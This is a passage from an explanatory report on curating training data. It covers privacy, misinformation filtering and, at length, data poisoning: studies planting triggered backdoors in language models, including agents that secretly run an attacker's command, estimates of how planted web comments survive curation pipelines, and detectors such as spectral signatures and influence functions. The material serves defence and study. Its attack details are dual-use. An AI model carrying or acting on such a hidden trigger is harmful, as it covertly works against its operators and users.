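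Researchers gave a model the first half of 965 training documents and compared its continuations with the second half to see how closely it reproduced them. Only 51 continuations had a high overlap score, and 36 of those were computer code or translated text, which are repetitive anyway. One exception was a long Estonian medical instruction text that had appeared in the training data several times, which supports removing duplicates.

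This test is encouraging but doesn't settle the privacy question, because a model could write a new paragraph that includes one real phone number and still get a low overlap score. Replacing numbers also doesn't help with a post that names a neighbour and describes her illness. To catch such a post, a program or person has to recognise that it links an identifiable person to something private, which is slower than matching the format of a bank account number.

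Selective use is harder to detect because each item may be harmless alone. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 accurate news reports of crimes in a city, and 900 concern immigrants, who committed 10% of the city's crimes. A model trained on it would associate immigrants with crime far more strongly than the facts justify. Checking each report would reveal no errors, so the team has to compare the proportions in the dataset with an outside figure, such as police statistics, which can also be biased. State media raises the same problem, since an outlet can publish accurate reports and leave out whatever embarrasses the government.

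There are two good reasons to distrust the label "malinformation". It depends on intent, which isn't visible in the text. A medical record reads the same whether the patient or a vengeful former partner posted it. Malinformation is also true by definition, so a government or company can apply the label to any fact it dislikes. A manufacturer could call a leaked memo about its dangerous product malinformation, even if everyone else saw the leak as a public service.

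The best approach is for staff to ask whether a passage exposes a private person's address, health, finances or intimate life, and whether the public has a strong reason to know, instead of screening for the poster's intent. They can answer both questions from the text and its source without guessing why someone posted it. Under this rule, a leaked memo would stay, perhaps with junior employees' phone numbers deleted, and a former partner's medical records would be removed. Some cases remain difficult, such as the health of a serving president, but embarrassment to an institution would never be a reason for removal.

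### Ways to screen, and what they cost

**Source lists** take the least effort to apply. Bergmanis and colleagues removed pages from websites that EU sanctions or national regulators had restricted, including the Pravda network. They still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so they sorted it into 200 groups by topic and deleted the groups whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues, about 5% of the Russian documents. They argue that Russian text on these subjects is one-sided because Russian law punishes dissent.

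A topic filter also deletes true reports and dissenting views on the same topics, and the team acknowledges that it may have removed cultural and social nuance. The team didn't train a comparison model without the filter or test the finished model for political bias, so nobody knows how much the filter helped. Filtering by a list of websites can remove too little, because it misses copies of articles on unlisted sites. It can also remove a substantial share of the text in small languages. Government-controlled outlets supply 58.5% of the state media pages in Uyghur, and removing them would delete about a tenth of all the Uyghur text in that collection.

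**Checking claims against references** is more precise. In medicine, a program can compare statements with a knowledge graph, a database of established relations such as which drugs treat which diseases. Alber and colleagues' work points towards checking a model's output this way, and a team could also check its training text. But when falsehoods are rare, most of the flagged documents can be good ones. Suppose 100 of 10 million documents (0.001%) are false, and a checker catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of good documents. It would find 90 false documents and flag about 100,000 good ones. Checking only passages about drug doses and vaccines, where falsehoods are more common and more harmful, gives a far better ratio of correct to wrong flags. References also go out of date, and a checker would reject a new finding that contradicts an old textbook.

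**Down-weighting** works the same way for doubtful sources as for untraceable ones. At a quarter of the normal weight, 10 false passages beside 90 true ones count for about 2.7% of the text on their subject instead of 10%. But if a subject has no true passages, the false share is 100% at any weight above zero, so down-weighting does little about data voids. There, the team would need to add reliable text or delete the false text.

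**Labelling a claim as false instead of deleting it** keeps information that a model may need. A user might ask whether police really arrested 183 arsonists, and a model that has seen the rumour with its correction is better placed to answer. In the bushfire experiment, the corrected posts led to far fewer false claims about arrests than the original ones. But models trained on the corrected posts gave a wrong number of people charged in half of their answers, often 14 instead of 24, compared with 2 of 36 answers from models trained on neutral text. Writing corrections also takes much more work than deleting a page.

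A label has to state the correction in the text itself. Slocum and colleagues put a neutral tag at the start of every invented document to keep the trained model from bringing up the false claim in unrelated conversations, but the model still learned the claim. If a long article is split into pieces, a warning at the top may also end up in a different training example from the false sentence.

For most datasets, it makes sense to start by using source lists and removing duplicates, then check claims on subjects where a mistake would hurt someone. It is also worth writing corrections for well-known rumours that users are likely to ask about.

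### Who decides what is false

All of these methods need someone to supply the list or the reference. For some claims this is uncontroversial: the New South Wales police know how many people they charged, and a drug's official documentation gives its maximum dose. For others, the answer depends on which authority is chosen. In experiments on territorial disputes, Li and colleagues found that giving a model one country's state media moved its answers towards that country's claims. A developer who used either government's list to decide what is false would introduce the same bias into the training data.

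Official lists leave the developer with less to decide. Tilde treats the EU sanctions as a legal obligation, and the EU's General Court has upheld them. Tilde's topic filter rested only on the company's own judgement about Russian text. Both may be reasonable, but a government that can order developers to exclude sources from training data can also use that power against its critics. Russian law already punishes public opposition to the war in Ukraine.

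A source's classification on a list can change even when its articles don't. The database that Li and colleagues used reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to government-controlled in 2025. Under the new label, 58.3% of American state media pages in the English collection come from government-controlled outlets, compared with none under the previous year's label. A filter built on that database would have kept millions of pages one year and deleted them the next.

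A team can make exclusion decisions easier to challenge by treating factual errors and political disputes differently. It can remove or correct a wrong drug dose, but keep competing accounts of a border dispute with their sources attached, so that the model learns who claims what. It should also record which exclusion list it used and when, and who approved each exclusion. It should quarantine the removed text so that it can restore the pages if the list turns out to be wrong.

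## How poisoned data changes a model

A poisoner chooses training examples for their effect on a model, so the examples don't have to contain false claims. The poisoner may want to plant a backdoor. In 2025, researchers planted backdoors using 250 documents, and the attack worked about as well on models trained on 260 billion tokens as on models trained on 12 billion.

### What an attacker may want

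The three aims that Vassilev and colleagues list need different amounts of poison and leave different traces.

*Availability poisoning* makes a model worse for all users until it isn't worth using. In an early experiment, researchers trained a spam filter on spam padded with many words from ordinary emails. The filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and began blocking good mail. Label flipping, a cruder method, gives training examples the wrong labels and may require mislabeling a large share of the data. Developers can usually detect availability poisoning because accuracy on ordinary tests drops.

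*Targeted poisoning* changes the output on a few chosen inputs. For example, 1,000 planted images made a model mislabel one picture. It can also target a whole group, such as all the customers from one town, but the number of poisoned examples then has to grow with the size of the group. The false capitals and the bushfire rumour in the last section had a similar effect on a subject instead of a group, without any trigger.

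*Backdoor poisoning* changes how a model behaves when its input contains a trigger. In 2017, Gu and colleagues put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels to a single class. The trained classifier assigned that class to any image with the patch. Other researchers later used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition.

Even a way of writing can be a trigger. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) fine-tuned two small models on ordinary instructions mixed with offensive replies to prompts in African American Vernacular English. When these offensive examples made up 1% of the data, or roughly 40 examples, the smaller model's replies to prompts in that dialect became markedly more toxic, while its replies to the same prompts in Standard American English changed much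 less.

Attackers don't always control the labels. For instance, anyone can submit a file to some malware databases, but antivirus programs determine whether it is labeled malicious. Backdoor attacks typically need more poisoned examples when the attacker can't choose the labels.

### The attacker's problem and the developer's

Vassilev and colleagues describe the search for the most damaging poison as a problem with two levels, one inside the other. In symbols, the attacker tries to

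choose P to maximise A(θ*), where θ* is the θ that minimises L(θ; C + P)

C is the developer's clean data, and P is the set of at most k examples that the attacker adds. θ is the set of all the model's parameters, and L is the average loss over the clean and poisoned data together. θ* is the set of parameter values that training produces, and A measures how well the resulting model serves the attacker.

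The three aims differ only in A. For availability poisoning, A is the model's error on ordinary inputs. For targeted poisoning, A is the chance of the wrong answer on the chosen inputs. For a backdoor, A is the chance of the hidden behaviour when the trigger is present, minus a penalty for any change in behaviour when the trigger is absent, since a visible change would reveal the attack.

The developer solves the inner problem by ordinary training. The attacker has to choose P before training and predict the result, which is hard without knowing the model or the clean data, so most real attackers can only approximate the best P.

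The one-parameter temperature model is simple enough to solve exactly. Suppose the developer has 90 readings of 20 °C, the attacker can add ten, and the program that collects the data rejects anything above 50 °C. If the attacker's readings are all x, training gives

w = (90 × 20 + 10x) / 100 = 18 + 0.1x

An attacker who wants the highest possible w sets x = 50, and the model learns 23 °C, which is 3 °C too high. With 9,990 clean readings instead of 90, the same ten poisoned readings would raise the learned temperature by only 0.03 °C. In this model, the error is proportional to the poisoned share of the data.

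### Overall damage depends on the share

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how general damage grows with the poisoned share ε in language models. They trained each poisoned model alongside a matched control and compared the two models' perplexity on clean text. The relative increase, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ cεᵃ

Here c and a are constants fitted to the measurements. In a smooth model, a should be 2 because the clean loss is flat at its minimum and rises with the square of a small shift in the parameters. Doubling the poisoned share then quadruples the damage, as it would with the faulty thermometers in the section on tolerance.

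Halder and colleagues' language models didn't fit this rule. Their exponent wasn't a whole number, and both the exponent and c increased with model size. The paper proves that a smooth model can't generally produce such an exponent. It suggests that the cause is the large amount of information in rare, extreme examples, but for language models this is a hypothesis. The poison rates were higher than those in studies of backdoors. Because the damage depended on the share of the data that was poisoned, an attacker who wants to spoil a model that trains on trillions of tokens would have to supply an enormous amount of text.

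### Why clean data doesn't push back

Now give the temperature model a second parameter, v, that matters only when a trigger is present:

prediction = w + v × t

where t is 1 if the log entry contains a certain odd code and 0 if it doesn't. None of the 9,990 clean entries contains the code, so for every one of them the prediction is just w. Their loss doesn't depend on v, its gradient with respect to v is zero, and they never move v in either direction. The clean readings set w to 20. If the ten poisoned entries have the code and read 50 °C, they set v to 30. The finished model is exactly right on every clean entry and 30 degrees too high whenever the code appears. A million more clean readings would change neither number.

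More generally, poison competes only with the clean examples that bear on the same inputs. If there are k poisoned examples and m clean ones of that kind, the share that matters is

k / (k + m)

For availability poisoning, m is the whole clean dataset. For a false claim, m is the clean text on the same subject. For a backdoor whose trigger never occurs in clean data, m is zero and the share is 100%, however large the dataset is.

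Training moves the parameters in small steps, so one poisoned document is usually not enough. Suppose, for illustration, that each poisoned example closes 1% of the remaining gap between v and the attacker's target. Then v has covered 63% of the distance after 100 poisoned examples and 92% after 250, no matter how many clean examples came in between. The number of poisoned examples therefore matters more than their share.

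A real language model doesn't have a separate parameter for each trigger. Clean and poisoned text adjust the same parameters, so training on clean text can weaken a backdoor by accident. But it doesn't do so systematically, because the hidden behaviour doesn't raise the loss on text without the trigger.

### 250 documents at every size

Before 2025, researchers generally described pretraining attacks by the percentage of the data that the attacker controlled. The best-known example was a 2024 paper by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, which found that poisoning 0.1% of the data was enough to plant several kinds of backdoor. According to Abbas and colleagues, 0.001% was enough for the simplest kind, which made the model produce useless output. But all the models in the 2024 study trained on the same amount of text, so a given percentage was always the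 same number of documents. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether the percentage or the number of documents mattered.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated them in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for efficient training. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight set-ups. For each set-up, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data, and they repeated every combination three times with different random starting conditions, for a total of 72 models.

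Each poisoned document contained normal text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. To test for this hidden behaviour, the researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity, which is high for gibberish, of the two sets of continuations. They judged that an increase of more than 50 with the trigger meant that the text had noticeably broken down.

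With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed. The backdoor appeared at similar stages of training in models of different sizes, most consistently with 500 documents. By then, the models had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text.

The average poisoned document had 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000. That is 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens. The table compares the 250 documents with the number of documents of the same length that would make up 0.1% of each dataset.

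| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

If poisoning a model takes a fixed number of documents, larger models are easier targets, because a bigger crawl draws on more pages that an attacker could write or edit. They would be safer if an attacker needed a fixed percentage of the training data, since few people could place 155,000 documents in a dataset. The next section covers how likely poisoned pages are to get through a developer's filters.

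### Changing the behaviour, the mixture and the timing

Souly and colleagues also tested a subtler behaviour than gibberish, in which the model switches from English to German after the trigger but its text stays coherent. To save money, they resumed training from a published copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, saved halfway through its original training. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often, whatever the share.

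Packing many poisoned examples into one batch made each one less effective. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data, and a crowded batch uses up many examples in one step. They don't expect this to matter in practice, because a real attacker's documents would be spread thinly through the training data.

The stage of training also mattered little. The researchers took copies of Pythia saved about a quarter of the way through training, halfway through and just before the end, and trained them on heavily poisoned batches. At the same learning rate, all three learned the behaviour within four batches.

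Souly and colleagues tested a poisoned copy of Pythia on eight standard benchmarks, and none of its scores differed from the clean model's by more than one percentage point. Phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes set off the backdoor behaviour at first, but a little more clean training mostly stopped this. After that training, a tester trying similar phrases would be less likely to find the backdoor.

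### Counts in fine-tuning

The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

The researchers also trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. Whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the attack passed 80% success with somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. A formula they fitted to these runs implies that a hundredfold increase in the data raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success by about a sixth. They caution that other formulas would fit nearly as well.

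The learning rate had a larger effect than the amount of clean data. In a set of 1,000 examples, 20 poisoned ones were enough to pass 80% at the highest learning rate tested, and about 90 were enough at one-sixteenth of that rate. This agrees with the two-parameter model, where a larger step closes more of the gap.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested a more complex behaviour in 161 fine-tuning runs. Again, the number of poisoned examples determined whether the backdoor took hold, but no attack worked with fewer than 750.

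### How backdoors fade

Training on clean data weakens a backdoor. Once the German-switching attack was succeeding nearly 100% of the time in all the Pythia models, Souly and colleagues trained them on only clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The success rate fell slowly, and at different speeds for models that had received their poisoned data in different mixtures. The researchers compared only three mixtures, so they did not draw a general rule.

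In another test, the model received five poisoned batches near the end of a run of 143,000. The backdoor's success then declined roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Some of the backdoor remained when the run ended.

Fine-tuning removed more of the backdoor. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success rate to almost zero. Poisoning a model is therefore harder for an attacker whose documents appear early in training than for one whose documents appear late or are evenly spread. A later section covers whether safety training removes backdoors.

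### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where adding clean data made a backdoor much stronger. Clean data is usually expected to dilute poison or leave its effect unchanged.

Researchers told Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Its answers contained only numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists. This copy never answered in German, though the lists might have passed on the trait, as number lists did in the owl experiment on subliminal learning.

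Next, the researchers mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 that the original model had written for users with other names or no name. The copy trained on this mixture answered in German 72.0% of the time when the user was Michael and never otherwise. A copy trained for as many steps on the poisoned lists alone still gave no German answers, so longer training didn't explain the difference.

Their explanation is that the name Michael and the task of continuing numbers always occur together in the poisoned lists, so the data doesn't determine which of them the German goes with. Training tends to attach it to the task, so the German doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. Clean lists contain the same task without German, which leaves only the name to account for it. In the two-parameter model, if every entry contains the odd code, the data determines w + v but not how to split the total between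 them. Clean entries determine w, so the rest of the total must be v.

With the training set held at 30,000 examples, the share of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and was zero when none or all were. The effect also appeared outside number lists, in a small network trained to read handwritten digits. Its training data included 500 poisoned images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the wrong label, 7. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of those digits without the patch, the rate at which the patch made the network read other digits as 7 rose from 9.8% to 60.5%.

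The clean data had to resemble the poisoned data. Unrelated instructions didn't produce the effect on their own, and the attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. In an experiment with bird names, reducing the poisoned examples from 600 to 100 with the total unchanged cut the attack's success rate from 77.3% to 7.7%.

These were fine-tuning experiments, mostly on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. At 100,000 examples, one of the models learned to answer in German even without clean data. Still, the experiments show a weakness in the common precaution of training a test model only on the suspect batch. If a team sees nothing odd and merges the batch into its main dataset, it may create a backdoor that the test could not have revealed. The test should mix the suspect batch with ordinary data of the same kind.

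### How far the figure of 250 reaches

Souly and colleagues used 250 poisoned documents to plant one simple behaviour, writing gibberish after a trigger, in models of at most 13 billion parameters. This behaviour is easy to learn because any nonsense will do. The researchers left open whether more complicated behaviours need more documents.

The best evidence on that so far comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the earlier study. The researchers poisoned only the pretraining text of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to turn the models into agents, which carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The poisoned text was meant to teach a hidden behaviour, running a command of the attacker's choosing. In five runs with 250 poisoned documents, the finished agent never ran the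 attacker's command.

A 0.1% dose of poison was much more effective, and its effect grew with model size. When the trigger was one that might appear in ordinary requests, the finished agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts for 13.1% of test prompts at the smallest size, 51.9% at the middle size and 92.7% at the largest. All three sizes trained on the same text, so the larger models learned more from the same poison. When the trigger was a rare string, the rate was only 10.5% at the largest size. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

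Those results don't settle whether harder behaviours depend on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. Hu and colleagues also trained models of three sizes on 50,000 poisoned documents each, plus an amount of clean text suited to the model's size. The rare trigger worked 0.6% of the time on the smallest model, 20.8% on the middle one and 0.8% on the largest. They ran each size only once, so the differences may be mostly luck.

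| Hidden behaviour | Stage of poisoning | Dose that worked | Dose that failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write gibberish (Souly and colleagues) | Pretraining | 250 documents | 100 documents |
| Answer in German (Souly and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | 50 to 90 examples | 10 examples |
| Take a hidden extra action as an agent (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | Usually about 1,000 examples | Anything below 750 |
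| Run an attacker's command as an agent (Hu and colleagues) | Pretraining, then clean training | 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents | 250 documents |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers used different models, learning rates and definitions of success. But they show that 250 poisoned documents isn't a general threshold, and that a dataset with fewer isn't necessarily safe.

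These studies also did not test the largest commercial models, which have far more than 13 billion parameters. The evidence suggests that size won't protect them. Hu and colleagues' result supports this, as does a 2024 study by Bowen and colleagues, cited by Abbas and colleagues, in which a model with 72 billion parameters picked up hidden behaviours more easily than one with 1.5 billion.

Another limit is that the researchers chose the triggers themselves, so they could measure success by adding the right phrase to a prompt. A developer with a poisoned model doesn't know the phrase, or whether there is one, so a model that fails nearly every time in the laboratory could pass all of the developer's tests.

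The difference between count and share also affects how a team should run its dose experiments. Suppose a dataset of 10 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and the team tests it by training a small model on a random 1%. The sample will contain two or three poisoned documents, too few to have any effect, but the full training run will include all 250. If the team suspects a particular source, it should include every document from that source in the small run and sample only from the rest.

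## Screening a dataset for poison

A poisoned document can do harm only if it gets into the training set, and most web pages never get in. Developers turn raw pages into training text with a *curation pipeline*, a sequence of programs that extract the text, filter it and remove duplicates. Pipeline designers mostly weren't thinking of poison, but the programs discard so much text that they remove most poisoned documents. Detectors built to find the remaining poison work much better on small fine-tuning sets than on web crawls.

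### From a web comment to a training set

An attacker doesn't need to own a website to put text on it, because many sites let visitors leave comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would reach a training set by multiplying three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(extracted text includes the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

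Researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl archive and found comments on 3.4%. To avoid posting on real sites, they saved copies of the pages and replaced the comments with texts of about 37 words. They then ran the copies through the software used to build Dolma 3, a public training dataset from the Allen Institute for AI. The extraction program kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters. Multiplying the three rates gives an estimate that about 0.13% of all the scanned pages could carry a planted comment into the training data.

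| Step | Share that gets through | Pages left out of 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| The extracted text includes the comment | 71.9% | about 2,440 |
| Simple rules about the form of the page | 28.8% | about 700 |
| Filters for English | 40.4% | about 280 |
| Quality filter | 47.1% | about 130 |

The lack of a comment section rules out far more pages than any filter does. The simple rules stop more pages than the other filters, about 71% of those that reach them. But no step removes a page for being poisoned. Planting text made little difference to how often pages passed the filters, and pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time. The filters score whole pages, and one short comment rarely changes the score much.

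The 0.13% figure may be too high, because it counts every page that has comments. In a separate count of 372,883 such pages, only 23% accepted a comment from someone without an account. Counting only those pages would lower the figure to about 0.03%. Some sites also block automated posting in ways that can't be detected from a saved page.

In another respect, the 0.13% figure is too low. It is a share of the pages crawled, and because the filters remove most ordinary pages too, pages with comments make up a larger share of the finished dataset. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% of Dolma 3, but the Wikipedia figure is a share of the finished dataset, so the two aren't directly comparable. They also tested only one pipeline, and commercial developers may crawl and filter differently.

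At 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset, enough to plant the gibberish backdoor described in the last section. Graf and colleagues think an attacker could do that with automated posting. However, the documents in the backdoor experiment were far longer than a comment, so 250 pages that each contain one short comment may not have the same effect.

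Graf and colleagues used the same method to rule out online adverts as a route for poison. They examined more than a million advert slots in the crawl and found no text adverts, because Common Crawl saves each page before a browser would fetch its adverts. A crawler that waited for the adverts didn't collect any advertiser's text either, so developers who train on crawled text have little reason to screen for poisoned adverts of this kind.

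### What planted comparisons did to trained models

Graf and colleagues then tested the effect of such text by training models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with passages that favoured one of two rival companies, such as Boeing over Airbus. For each pair of companies, they wrote 20 new comparisons and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to the answer that favoured the attacker's choice or to the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference would favour the attacker's choice about 50% of the time.

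They repeated the test after *instruction tuning*, which is fine-tuning on example conversations so that the model follows requests instead of continuing text. The conversations contained no poison. The table shows how many percentage points higher each poisoned model scored than a clean model of the same size.

| Model size (parameters) | 0.001% poison, before tuning | 0.001% poison, after tuning | 0.1% poison, before tuning | 0.1% poison, after tuning |
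| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 million | +3.0 | +1.8 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +4.2 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +1.5 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +2.3 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before tuning, the lowest dose of poison, 0.001% of the training data, shifted the largest model almost four times as much as the smallest. The models trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so that dose was about 520,000 poisoned tokens for the largest model and 26,000 for the smallest. This fits the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data.

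Instruction tuning removed most of the shift, especially in larger models. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. With so few test comparisons, a remaining shift of two or three points could be due to chance. This is reassuring for ordinary chatbots, but anyone who downloads a pretrained model and uses it without tuning gets the full shift. The result also doesn't show that tuning removes backdoors, because the tuning conversations are unlikely to contain a backdoor's trigger.

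Some developers have another model rewrite web text before training on it, to improve its quality. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase several kinds of poisoned page. The gibberish survived in 1.2% of pages, one kind of trigger in 6.7%, and the claim that one company was better in 65.3%. Rewriting seems to remove odd strings more reliably than false claims. It also adds model-written text to the dataset, which a team may be trying to limit.

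### Faulty text that websites serve on purpose

Some people try to corrupt training data as a protest. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes artists and authors who object to AI companies using their work, and activists who hope that less reliable models will discourage companies from scraping the web. It warns that the corrupted data could instead harm other systems, such as those used in medicine or banking, whose developers often use narrower datasets and fewer checks.

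The best-known poisoning tool is Nightshade, which artists use to alter a picture before posting it. People barely notice the change, but a model trained on enough of these pictures learns the wrong idea of what they show. According to research cited in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, fewer than 100 altered images can corrupt an image generator's response to a particular prompt, though simple image processing weakens this kind of protection.

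Poison Fountain is a service that returns faulty text or code, and website owners can forward suspected AI crawlers to it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* collected 2,000 of its responses in August 2026, and three of the researchers checked a sample of 322 by hand. They found at least one defect, such as reversed logic or misuse of a real software library, in 66.5% of the code samples. The text had errors at a similar rate. For example, one fluent sports report was about the Fort Worth Astros, a team that doesn't exist.

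The researchers ran the code through the public curation pipeline of StarCoder2, an open model for writing code. The pipeline passed 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code and 95.0% of ordinary GitHub files. Of the hand-checked samples that passed, 65.2% were defective, almost the same share as before filtering. A program can easily check that code is well formed, but checking that it does what it should requires running or understanding it.

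Less of Poison Fountain's text survived filtering. Three public pipelines for web text passed 0.1%, 13.0% and 50.8% of it. Most of the removals came from a formatting rule that removed genuine technical documentation at an even higher rate, so the pipelines weren't detecting the errors. The researchers also tested three poisoning attacks from earlier papers, and the poisoned versions survived filtering at rates within about 6 percentage points of those of the clean originals.

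Nepenthes is a crawler trap that wastes a crawler's time by generating an endless maze of linked pages, filled with text that makes sense for only a few words at a time. The researchers searched for these pages in FineWeb, a public dataset filtered from Common Crawl. Two of the crawls behind FineWeb had stored 36 pages from the maze. FineWeb kept more than 443 million documents from those crawls, and the researchers found one Nepenthes page among them.

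One page of nonsense won't harm a model. The researchers didn't train any model on the tools' output, so its effect is unknown. The FineWeb search couldn't have found anything from Poison Fountain, which launched in December 2025, after the crawls that FineWeb covers. Common Crawl stored 14 documents from the service in the first half of 2026, so the amount reaching public archives from its own address is still tiny.

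### Outliers in the model's internal representations

Detectors designed for poison look for signs other than low quality. A common approach is to train a model on the suspect data and examine its *representations*, the internal numbers it computes for each example. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) explains that if a trigger determines the label, the model learns to detect it, so the representations of examples with the trigger become more similar to one another than to those of clean examples with the same label.

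The *spectral signature* method turns this into a score. For all the examples with one label, a program finds the average representation, h̄, and the direction v in which the representations vary most. An example with representation h then gets the score

((h − h̄) · v)²

Suppose a classifier represents each image internally as two numbers, and the dataset has ten images labelled "dog". Eight are real dogs, two at each of the points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The other two are wolves with a trigger, both at (10, 0). The average is (2, 0), and the images vary most in the first number, so each image's score is the squared difference between its first number and the average of 2. Each poisoned image scores 64, while no clean image scores more than 9.

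The method gets worse as the poison gets rarer. If a share ε of the images is poisoned and lies at distance d from the clean average, it adds

ε(1 − ε)d²

to the variance in that direction. Two poisoned images in ten add 16, which dwarfs the clean images' variance of 0.5. Two in 1,000 add only 0.2. A real model has hundreds of internal numbers or more, and clean photographs vary a lot in some directions, such as from light to dark backgrounds. The direction of greatest variation would then probably have nothing to do with the trigger, and the poisoned images could get ordinary scores.

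Looking at more than one direction can help. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) found that the setting researchers normally used was not the best in over two-thirds of the attacks tested. More than ten directions worked best at low poison rates, and three or fewer at high rates. A team screening its data doesn't know the poison rate, so it doesn't know how many directions to use.

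*Activation clustering* uses the same representations but divides the examples with each label into two groups and treats the smaller group as suspect. It produces two groups even when the data is clean. The version in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) flags the smaller group only if it is small enough, but this doesn't eliminate false alarms. The paper's spectral rule flags the 10% of images with the highest scores within each label, even when none is poisoned. The paper therefore includes tests with no poison, and a team should run the same kind of test on data it trusts before interpreting any flags.

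*Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) compares the assumptions behind earlier detectors. Activation clustering scored close to 100% on backdoors in two small image datasets, but it fails when poisoned examples don't form a separate group. SPECTRE, which uses robust statistics to estimate how the clean data varies, works well at low poison rates but needs the poison to leave a detectable pattern. Deep k-NN compares each example with its nearest neighbours in representation space and discards examples that don't fit.

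Several of these methods depend on labels. Web text for pretraining has no labels such as "dog", so there is no natural group to average over. The same methods also require training a model on the suspect data first, which takes little compute for a small classifier but a lot for a large language model.

### Unusual influence on the model

Another approach measures how much each example changes the trained model. An *influence function* estimates how the loss on a trusted validation example would change if one training example counted slightly more:

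influence = −(validation gradient) × H⁻¹ × (training gradient)

H describes how sharply the training loss curves around its minimum. In the one-parameter temperature model, H is 2. Training on the ten readings from the start, nine of 20 °C and one corrupted to 120 °C, gives w = 30. For a validation reading of 20, the gradient is 2 × (30 − 20) = 20. The corrupted reading has a gradient of −180 and an influence of 1,800, so giving it more weight would raise the validation loss. Each good reading has an influence of −200, one-ninth as large in magnitude.

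Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) tested this approach on models that summarise documents in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*. They fine-tuned nine models on sets of 2,000 to 30,000 examples. Some examples had poisoned summaries that reversed the document's sentiment, added abuse, changed a fact or introduced a stereotype. They ranked the examples by their influence on 1,000 clean documents. The top fifth contained 87–89% of the poisoned examples, and the top tenth 71–73%.

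The poison made up between 2.5% and 50% of the data. The top fifth can contain most of the poison only at the lighter doses, because if half the examples are poisoned, it has room for at most 40% of the poisoned ones. At a dose of 5%, only about 22% of the top fifth would be poisoned. Thota and Nilizadeh therefore ran further checks on the top fifth, such as comparing the sentiment of each summary with that of its document. In the end, 85–92% of the examples they flagged were poisoned. This is a good result, but each check looked for a kind of harm that the researchers already had in mind.

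The method suits their attacks, which had no triggers. It could miss a backdoor, because the validation documents don't contain the trigger. In the last section's two-parameter model, every poisoned entry has exactly zero influence on clean validation entries. More generally, the less a backdoor affects the model's behavior on clean inputs, the less influence this method can measure.

### Duplicates, verified examples and second models

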